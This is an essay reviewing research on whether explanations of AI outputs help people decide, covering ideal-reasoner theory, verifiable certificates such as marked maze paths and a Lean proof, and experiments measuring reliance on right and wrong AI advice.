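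The user in the worked example gained from the explanation because she hadn't seen the photograph. A family doctor who receives only a report from a remote clinic might be in this position. More often, users have the whole input, such as a patient's complete medical record, but no time to read it.

In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model such users mathematically. In their model, a program has access to every feature of a case and shows the user a few of them. They distinguish naive users, who learn only from the values of the features they see, from sophisticated users, who also consider why the program chose those features. For example, if a program that normally highlights irregular borders highlights the pigment instead, a sophisticated doctor infers that the border is probably regular.

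A selection that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. They tested the idea in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten features to suit each home cut the simulated reader's losses by more than half compared with showing the same selection for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features, because some features misled the reader more than they helped.

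That could never happen to an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore what she doesn't need. Guo and Spiess note that earlier work by Guo, Hullman and colleagues assumes that people respond optimally to signals. The highlighted features in Guo and Spiess's own model are facts about the home, not reports of what drove a prediction, so a heat map would provide the same benefit only if the regions that influenced the classifier were also the ones the doctor most needed to see.

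### Users who don't know the rates

The ideal reasoner also knows the distribution p. In the worked example, she knows that lesions are malignant 95% of the time when the explanation cites the border and 57.5% of the time when it cites the ruler. A real doctor has rarely seen such figures and may guess badly. Suppose she recognizes that a ruler isn't a symptom, but underestimates how often flags based on one are correct and takes no biopsy in those cases. If e is 0.5, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, below the 0.80 she would have scored without the explanation.

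Someone with no relevant knowledge can't use the explanation at all. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove a related result about people who already see the model's prediction. An explanation derived only from the model can't improve their understanding of the task, or of when the model is wrong, unless they have some intuitions about the task. Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

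However, a record of how often the model was correct when it highlighted "basketball" would also help the alien, which could then use the highlight as a signal without understanding it. The calculations in the worked example likewise don't depend on what the words "border" and "ruler" mean, and would be the same if the words were replaced with the letters A and B.

Doctors usually know something about the rates, but they may still count the same evidence twice. Suppose that one mole in five is malignant and that an irregular border raises the probability to one in two. A doctor sees a mole with an irregular border, and then a classifier flags it. The classifier flags every mole with an irregular border and no others, so the flag adds no information, and she should still put the probability at 50%. If she counts the flag as separate evidence of the same strength, she will arrive at 80%. *A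 Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of mistake correlation neglect. An explanation that cited the border could prevent it without giving her new information about the mole.

The result is even less of a problem for explanations given to people like Elena, the loan applicant. Hullman and colleagues also describe her kind of decision, in which an applicant wants to know what changes would alter the lender's output. The unknown state is then a fact about the lender's model. An ideal reasoner would know how the model behaves, but Elena doesn't, so a faithful explanation can give her the information she needs.

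### Users with limited time and reasoning

Proposition 1 also assumes unlimited reasoning. In the formal sense, anyone who sees the number 8,633 has all the information needed to know that it is 89 × 97, but most people would still learn something if a calculator displayed the factors. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limits. By this measure, computation can create information, which is impossible under the standard theory. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that standard measures of information assume unlimited computing power, so they don't capture what limited observers can learn.

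Hullman and colleagues describe two ways in which such limits leave room for explanations to help. A misinformed user, in their terms, forms less accurate beliefs than the input would allow. For example, a dermatologist might be unable to weigh dozens of visual details but could more easily learn how often a highlighted border goes with cancer. A misoptimizing user has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps because she is in a hurry. She might compare the highlighted features with those she would have used, and follow the prediction more closely when they match.

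An explanation can help both kinds of user but is not certain to help either, because the highlighted features can look just as sensible when the classifier is wrong.

The model may also be too complicated for anyone to understand. Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, study someone who must choose a single policy for all cases and can understand only simple models. For example, a regulator might have to decide where to allow self-driving cars. They prove that if she cares about the average result and her payoffs have a fairly simple form, a linear regression of the model's outputs on its inputs is as useful to her as a full understanding of the model. If she cares about the worst case, she does no better with any explanation of the kind they consider than she would without one.

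The positive half of this result is less favourable to explanations than it sounds, because the regulator would do equally well if someone told her the model's average output. Only that average affects her choice, and a regression preserves it. The negative half holds because a short explanation always leaves the model's behaviour on some inputs unspecified, and one of those inputs may be the worst case.

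### Three values of explanation

The ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation itself, so Hullman and colleagues use her to measure how much a real user could gain. They define three quantities, which the table calculates for the 100 flagged lesions with e = 0.7, again using invented scores. An ideal reasoner would score 0.88 with the photographs, 0.83 with only the doctors' judgments of them, and 0.88 with both. The doctors score 0.82 without explanations and 0.84 with them.

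| Value | Definition | What it measures | Lesion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R_X − R_∅ | How much useful information the input contains | 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08 |
| Human-complementary | R_{H, X} − R_H, where H is the person's own judgment | How much of that information people aren't already using | 0.88 − 0.83 = 0.05 |
| Behavioral | Average score with the explanation minus average score without it | How much people's decisions actually improve | 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02 |

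The name "theoretic value of explanation" is somewhat misleading, because Z doesn't appear in the definition. The quantity is the same for every method of explanation, so researchers can use it to identify tasks poorly suited to explanations, but not to find the best method. It is an upper limit only for people who have no information beyond X. A doctor who can feel the mole, or ask the patient about it, might do better than the ideal reasoner who has only a photograph.

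Researchers measure the behavioral value in a controlled experiment. It can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretic value if people do very badly without explanations. If the doctors had scored 0.75 without explanations and 0.85 with them, the behavioral value would be 0.10, although the photographs are worth only 0.08 to an ideal reasoner. Without explanations, those doctors would have scored higher by taking a biopsy of every flagged lesion.

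Hullman and colleagues advise researchers to calculate the theoretic and human-complementary values before running an experiment. If either is small, there is little reason to expect an explanation to help people extract more from the input. One of their illustrations involves predicting the selling price of a house. Knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the reasoner already had people's price estimates, the reduction was only 9 points, because those estimates reflected much of the same information.

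All three values depend on the utility, which a clinic may not be able to specify exactly. For such cases, Hullman and colleagues propose calculating the theoretic value for every possible threshold and taking the lowest result. This is a severe test, and the explanations in the worked example would fail a similar one because they add nothing to the score when e is 0.5.

### The chest X-ray demonstration

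Hullman and colleagues tried the method on hospital records. The unknown state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they determined from two blood tests with age-dependent cut-offs. The decision was again whether to do a biopsy, and not doing one scored 0.5. They trained a network to predict the condition from chest X-rays and explained its predictions with LIME, SHAP and examples. The examples were the most similar X-rays that the network had labelled the same way and the most similar that it had labelled the opposite way.

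Few X-rays are exactly alike, which makes R_X hard to estimate. If every image in the data is unique, a reasoner who has memorised the data will appear perfect. Hullman and colleagues therefore grouped similar images and rejected any grouping that worked noticeably better on the data used to build it than on the rest.

The theoretic value was about 0.12, so an ideal reasoner could use the X-rays to raise her score by about a quarter, from roughly 0.5 to 0.62. The examples carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions in the comparison reflected almost none of the useful information in the images.

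That doesn't mean the radiologists had missed it. Hullman and colleagues had no record of real biopsy decisions, so they simulated them by applying a rule to eight findings from the radiologists' written reports. The radiologists wrote those reports to describe an image, not to predict a blood test result. The demonstration also didn't measure a behavioral value. It shows that the X-rays contained information that an explanation might help a doctor use, but not that any of the explanations would do so. The task is also artificial, since a doctor could order the two blood tests.

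### What the score leaves out

A commenter on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised a different kind of objection, pointing out that radiologists are responsible for their decisions and may refuse to use a system they can't review, however accurate it is. An explanation could then be worth having because it makes them willing to use the system, even if they would make better decisions by simply following its recommendations.

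Another reader imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students would enrol out of indignation and do worse on a score that counts only regret, but the reader thought they should have the explanation anyway. Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases where the score is wrong or incomplete. The paper also accepts that the approach is poorly suited to some decisions, such as whether to invest in a new kind of company whose prospects can't be judged from past data.

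These are good reasons to give people explanations, but they don't weaken Proposition 1, which holds for any utility. The student benefits because she learns something that matters to her about the department, but an ideal reasoner with the counsellor's data would already have known it.

### Explanations designed to add information

Later work uses the framework to design explanations as well as to judge them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to show how each feature affects the value a prediction adds to an existing human judgment. In an online experiment, participants who saw this explanation alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than those who saw SHAP alone.

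In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text and list relevant points that an existing recommendation had missed. They tested it with 232 people, who judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. All participants saw the conversations and a recommendation based on the judgments of one demographic group. The correct answer was the majority view of a much larger set of annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% of the time with the lists.

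An ideal reasoner who had the conversation and the recommendation would have gained nothing from the lists, so the improvement must be due to the limits of real readers. But the lists contained what the recommendation had left out rather than an explanation of the recommendation, and ordinary explanation methods don't try to identify such omissions.

When participants saw another model's direct prediction instead of a list, they were right only 48.2% of the time, although an ideal reasoner could have learned more from the prediction. They could not tell when to believe the prediction, but they could check each point on a list against the conversation.

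## Explanations that let the user check the answer

Someone who can check an answer for herself has less need to know how a system reached it. Fok and Weld (2023) build on this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets her check whether the AI's answer is correct. Their theory covers people who receive a recommendation about a single case and make the final decision themselves. Fok and Weld accept that explanations have other uses, such as debugging a model.

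Their test of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is harder than improving the person's accuracy. An explanation that persuaded a doctor to always follow a more accurate classifier would improve her decisions, but the two together would do no better than the classifier alone.

Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification misreports how they got there, but it is still useful if a listener can check it. Conversely, a complete list of a large linear model's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by before adding up the results, is perfectly faithful but would not help a user confirm an output.

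### Marked paths and certificates

The main example is an AI system that answers whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A user who is told only "yes" must either trust the answer or search the maze herself, which may mean exploring every dead end. If the system also marks a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Her effort then depends on the length of the path rather than the number of dead ends.

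Fok and Weld compare the marked path to a certificate, a term from the theory of computation for extra information that makes a "yes" answer quick to confirm. One well-known problem is to decide, for a set of points with lines joining some of them, whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 40 points there are 3⁴⁰ possible colourings, or about 12 billion billion, but someone who receives a successful colouring only has to look at each line once to check it. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a certificate for any "yes" answer, and that a fast way of solving it would give a fast way of solving every other problem with such certificates. Computers can solve mazes much more easily, in time roughly proportional to the maze's size, so the comparison is only about the gap between finding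 an answer and checking it.

Checking a marked path can confirm that a maze has a solution, but can't show that it has none. If the path crosses a wall, the user learns that this path fails, but another might succeed. If the system answers "no", it has no path to mark. In a flat maze, it could instead mark an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every graph that can't be coloured with three colours.

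A perfect check would allow complementary performance even with a poor system. Suppose the user accepts every answer that passes the check and otherwise solves the problem herself. She is then wrong only when she and the system would both have been wrong. If the system is right with probability a, she is right with probability h, and their errors are unrelated, the probability that they are right together is

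1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

This is higher than both a and h whenever both are strictly between 0 and 1. In Fok and Weld's example, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly and gets help from a system that classifies 10% correctly. With a perfect check, Avery's accuracy rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 82%.

Whether an explanation lets the user check the answer depends on the question as well as the format. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the user can confirm the answer by reading the sentence. If it labels a film review "positive" and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld also imagine a system that has to say which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path. They predict that marking one path wouldn't help the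 user much, but that marking the shortest path to each exit would. The second prediction seems too optimistic, because the user would still have to trust that each marked path was the shortest to its exit, unless the maze had only one route to each.

A different objection is to the word "only" in Fok and Weld's thesis. An explanation can reveal a mistake even if it can't confirm that an answer is right. Fok and Weld agree that a doctor should worry if a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. But they think such warnings seldom improve decisions, because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons and sometimes give the right answer for a bad one. They add that a user who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch. That takes time, but it doesn't make the decision less accurate. A dermatologist who re-examines a mole because the heat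 map highlighted a ruler may avoid an error.

### The experiments up to 2023

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not achieve complementary performance. These tasks included predicting whether defendants would reoffend, detecting fake reviews and choosing treatments for sepsis. Most of the explanations were feature attributions. Three other results are ambiguous, because people did just as well when they saw only the system's recommendations and confidence scores. The remaining five tasks show complementary performance, and they are the only ones where Fok and Weld judge that the explanations let people check the answer. These five were trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two kinds of multiple-choice test with interactive explanations.

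The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the two groups of tasks differ in other ways. For example, nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, and chance affects the outcome, so no explanation could have let people verify those predictions. Explanations can also help without producing complementary performance. In some of the 21 cases, they improved people's decisions, but the AI alone did even better.

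Fok and Weld cite a similar finding from psychology. Laughlin and Ellis showed in 1986 that a group working on a mathematical problem needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that person can demonstrate it to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Questions of judgment, such as whether to grant a loan, may have no demonstrable solution.

More recent work suggests that a partial check can be enough. Guo, Hartline and colleagues found that lists of omitted points helped people judge conversations, although no list could prove the verdict. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also want researchers to concentrate on verification instead of explanations produced after the fact, but by verification they mean that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. A reliabilist would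 welcome such tests, but they don't let a user check a particular output.

### The maze experiments

The maze result in the table comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, the tendency to accept a system's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because studying the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

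To test this, they recruited 731 people online and showed them mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, each with four exits, only one of which was correct. The researchers simulated the AI and made its suggestions correct 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Participants practised first alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. They then solved 30 mazes without feedback, six of them with wrong suggestions, or 15 mazes if they were given the 50 × 50 size. Whenever a suggestion was wrong, the path shown with it went through a wall.

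| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion alone or with a marked path | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Marked path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the marked path in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the path made an error | Overreliance fell to zero with the most obvious version |
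| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | The price of getting an explanation | People gave up more for explanations in harder mazes, and more for marked paths than for written directions |

Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the marked path to help in medium mazes too. In an unplanned analysis of the large mazes, the marked path also made people more accurate than the suggestion alone did. This is a weaker result than complementary performance, which requires people using the AI to do better than either people or the AI alone.

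The second study gives the clearest evidence that effort matters. The written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", contained the same information as the marked path, but people given the directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. An ideal reasoner could have solved the maze at once, so neither explanation would have helped her.

In one version of the third study, the path turned blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The result has little practical use, since a real system that could detect that its path crossed a wall could reject the path instead of recommending it.

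The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The smaller amount changed after each choice. On average, participants gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a marked path than for written directions.

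These experiments also support the claim that faithfulness often doesn't matter. The AI was simulated, so the marked paths could not have reflected any actual computation, but they still helped people.

It is harder to say how far the results apply outside mazes. Every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken path, and participants could learn during practice that a broken path meant a wrong answer. Heat maps often show no such sign. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations and that highlights in most applications give incomplete information about a model. They also mention a study in which clinicians had no time to engage with feature-based explanations and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Their request is reasonable if studying an explanation takes effort and doesn't settle the diagnosis.

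### Outputs that nobody can verify

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, first considers whether people can verify an output. They can verify some outputs independently, for example by looking at a picture labelled "cat" or taking a biopsy of a mole labelled "malignant". They can also judge a move in a game by whether it helps to win. But they can't verify that a system has chosen the best candidate for a job, because even if the new employee does well, someone else might have done better. Robbins also counts the creative output of generative AI as unverifiable, though people can and should verify any factual claims in it.

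Robbins thinks that when people can verify an output, an explanation may teach them something but has no ethical value. Researchers could investigate an unexpected feature that a mole classifier relied on, and a chess player could learn from the reason for a surprising move. But a doctor who can order a biopsy already has all the control she needs over the diagnosis, and learning that the classifier based its label on a certain edge pattern adds nothing to that control.

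This is convincing when the check is quick and people apply it to every output. Biopsies are slower, and doctors have little reason to order one for a mole that they and the classifier both consider benign, so a missed melanoma may go unnoticed until it grows. An explanation that revealed a bad basis for the label "benign" could prompt the doctor to order a biopsy. Robbins's division also groups a picture of a cat with a large maze because people can verify both answers without help, but only the maze takes enough effort to check that a marked path would be useful.

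Explanations seem more necessary when users can't verify an output, since they have little else to judge it by. Robbins denies that methods such as SHAP can meet this need. Members of a hiring committee argue about which qualities matter and why, but a list of influential features doesn't explain why those features matter. Robbins compares using such a method to asking an outside committee to guess what the hiring committee considered, given only the applications and the final choice. An explanation that doesn't mention race also doesn't prove that a recommendation is fair, because the model might have used a combination of other features that nobody recognises as a proxy for race.

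### A proof too long to read

In mathematics, a check can justify belief in an answer even if nobody understands how to reach it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points are connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long, more than any person could read, and is written in the language Lean.

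A computer can read them, however. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in English, lists four conditions that the proof met:

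- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

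People still had to read the formal statement to check that it was the right theorem. But the statement is a tiny part of the whole, and they could leave the rest to the checkers.

A mathematician who believes the result is in a better position than a doctor who believes a reliable classifier. The doctor relies on the classifier's record, and the label in front of her may be one of its errors. The mathematician doesn't need to know how often Claude's arguments are correct, because the checkers would have rejected a bad one. She still has to rely on the checkers and the people who ran them.

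Her belief is justified, but she may have no idea why the hypothesis is true. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". In late November, Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that no conventional explanation of the argument was available.

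No program could give a doctor a certificate, like the Lean proof, that its label for a mole is correct, because whether the mole is malignant depends on the state of its cells, which no one can determine by logic alone.

### Explanation or evidence

It is doubtful whether a certificate explains anything. Vasconcelos and colleagues count their marked paths as explanations, relying on a 1948 account by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in which an explanation shows that the thing to be explained follows logically from certain premises. A valid path does imply which exit is correct. But philosophers have long objected that this account counts too many things as explanations. The height of a flagpole follows from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. In any case, the path implies only that the exit is correct,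 not that the AI would suggest it.

Aristotle required more of a demonstration than valid deduction. In a passage that the mathematician Andrew Granville quotes, he says its premises must be both true and "explanatory of the conclusion". Mathematicians don't yet know whether the Lean proof meets this standard, but they can believe the theorem before they find out.

A quoted source is even less like an explanation. The sentence about Ulm is evidence that the answer is correct, but it doesn't explain why Einstein was born there. It may not explain why the system gave that answer either, because the system could have learned the answer in training and found the sentence afterwards. The sentence is equally good evidence whether the system used it to produce the answer or found it later.

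If an AI explanation is information about why a system produced an output, then certificates and quotations are usually evidence supplied alongside the answer, though the same thing can be both. A program that solves mazes by searching for a path can display the path it found, which shows the user where the answer came from and lets her check it. But she could check the path just as easily if a different program had drawn it. Fok and Weld's theory therefore supports giving people evidence they can check more than it supports explaining outputs to them. It also barely weakens the argument that explanations add little to a user's justification, since the information that helped people in the experiments was about the maze.

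## What experiments with users have found

Most explanations of predictive models don't include anything the user can use to check the answer, such as a marked path or a quoted source. They might still help her tell right outputs from wrong ones, for instance if wrong outputs tend to come with odd-looking heat maps. Researchers have tested this by asking people to make decisions with and without explanations. On the whole, explanations have made people more willing to follow the AI but not much better at noticing its errors.

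### What an experiment has to compare

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to know how well people do alone, with the AI's output, and with the output plus an explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes such an experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The middle figure shows that the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point gain. The remaining 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

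The experiment must also include wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice to keep the study short. Anything that made people follow the advice more often, even an irrelevant explanation, would have improved their accuracy.

For the same reason, higher agreement with an AI is not evidence that people's beliefs are better justified. In the invented example below, a classifier labels 100 moles "benign" or "malignant" and gets 80 right. A doctor then decides whether to accept each label.

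| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions | Accepted labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70 | 86% |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88% | 76 | 82% |

The explanations raise both the doctor's agreement with the classifier and her accuracy, but she becomes worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. The labels she accepts are slightly less likely to be correct than before. Her accuracy rises only because she more often follows a classifier that is usually right. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following it every time. Researchers therefore need to report separately what people do with right outputs and what they do with wrong ones.

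People can also follow an AI too rarely, which researchers call under-reliance. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Any explanation that persuaded them to accept the AI's answer instead would have improved their accuracy, whatever it contained.

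Telling people how accurate a model is doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman also cites, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time.

### The meta-analysis

The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of earlier experiments. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept the 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contain 106 experiments, which supplied 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions.

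Their measure of effect size is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary, and makes a small correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with an AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementary performance.

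Explanations made almost no difference to either result:

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to questions such as how to divide work between people and AI.

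The comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment that assigns explanations at random, because it pools experiments on different tasks, and researchers may have chosen to add explanations where the task was harder. The results also vary widely between experiments, so some kinds of explanation could help and others harm even if the average difference is near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether, for example, explanations work better with some types of AI than with others. Overall performance also doesn't show whether gains when the AI was right offset losses when it was wrong.

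Who was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, where people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. If so, knowing about birds helps a user recognise a wrong label even without an explanation.

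### What people do with wrong outputs

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in earlier experiments that had seemed to favour explanations. The AI was always more accurate than the people it was helping, so they could improve just by copying it. In one experiment on fake reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%.

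Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned five cents for every correct answer, plus a larger bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

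On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

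Better explanations didn't solve this. Bansal and colleagues tried using phrases selected by a person as explanations, and presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. The second change made people less inclined to follow doubtful recommendations but didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of those who saw both changes together called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

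Clinicians might use explanations more critically than online workers judging beer reviews. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians read the history and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed two patients alone, then six with an AI model, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

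For three of the six AI cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The table shows how their accuracy changed from a baseline of 73%.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
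| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps reduced the harm by about two points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The result is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a complete remedy. This is disappointing because the maps revealed the bias by highlighting signs of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia, in patients over 80. Ferrario and Loi imagined a dermatologist who sees that the influential pixels lie far from the lesion and rejects the output. The clinicians had the same kind of reason to reject the output, yet most of the harm remained. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating.

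In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured how explanations change people's degrees of belief. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. For every case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from the language model ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. The payment rule made honest reports the most profitable. The model's recommendations were right 73.4% of the time. Some students also saw its clinical reasons, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

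In the paper's main table, when the AI was right, students gave the correct diagnosis an average of 87.4 points without an explanation and 93.7 with one. When the AI was wrong, they gave the correct diagnosis 14.3 points without an explanation and 9.4 with one. The abstract reports slightly smaller effects. Explanations did the most harm to students who started with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice. These students left 35.7 points on the right diagnosis when the advice came without an explanation, but only 21.3 when it came with one.

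Explanations still raised the students' overall average from about 68 points to 71, because the AI was usually right. But a student who always put all 100 points on the AI's diagnosis would have averaged about 73. The students improved by coming closer to copying the AI, as in the invented example of the doctor.

### Experiments from 2026

More recent experiments have found similar results with newer kinds of explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's answers after they saw a prediction and again after they saw an explanation of it, which separates the explanation's effect from the prediction's. When the prediction was wrong, people were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed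 a modest effect in either direction.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote the explanations. People relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, most clearly when they saw predictions without explanations. Explanations increased their reliance, but much of the added reliance was on incorrect predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but its results agree with those of Bansal and colleagues and Khanna and colleagues.

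*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which would take someone from being right 60% of the time to about 63.5%. The confidence interval runs from no increase to 33%, so the evidence for a benefit is thin. The experiment also found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the advice depended on whether the advice was right. It therefore isn't clear that any benefit came from people using the explanations to spot errors.

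### Why explanations can make wrong outputs persuasive

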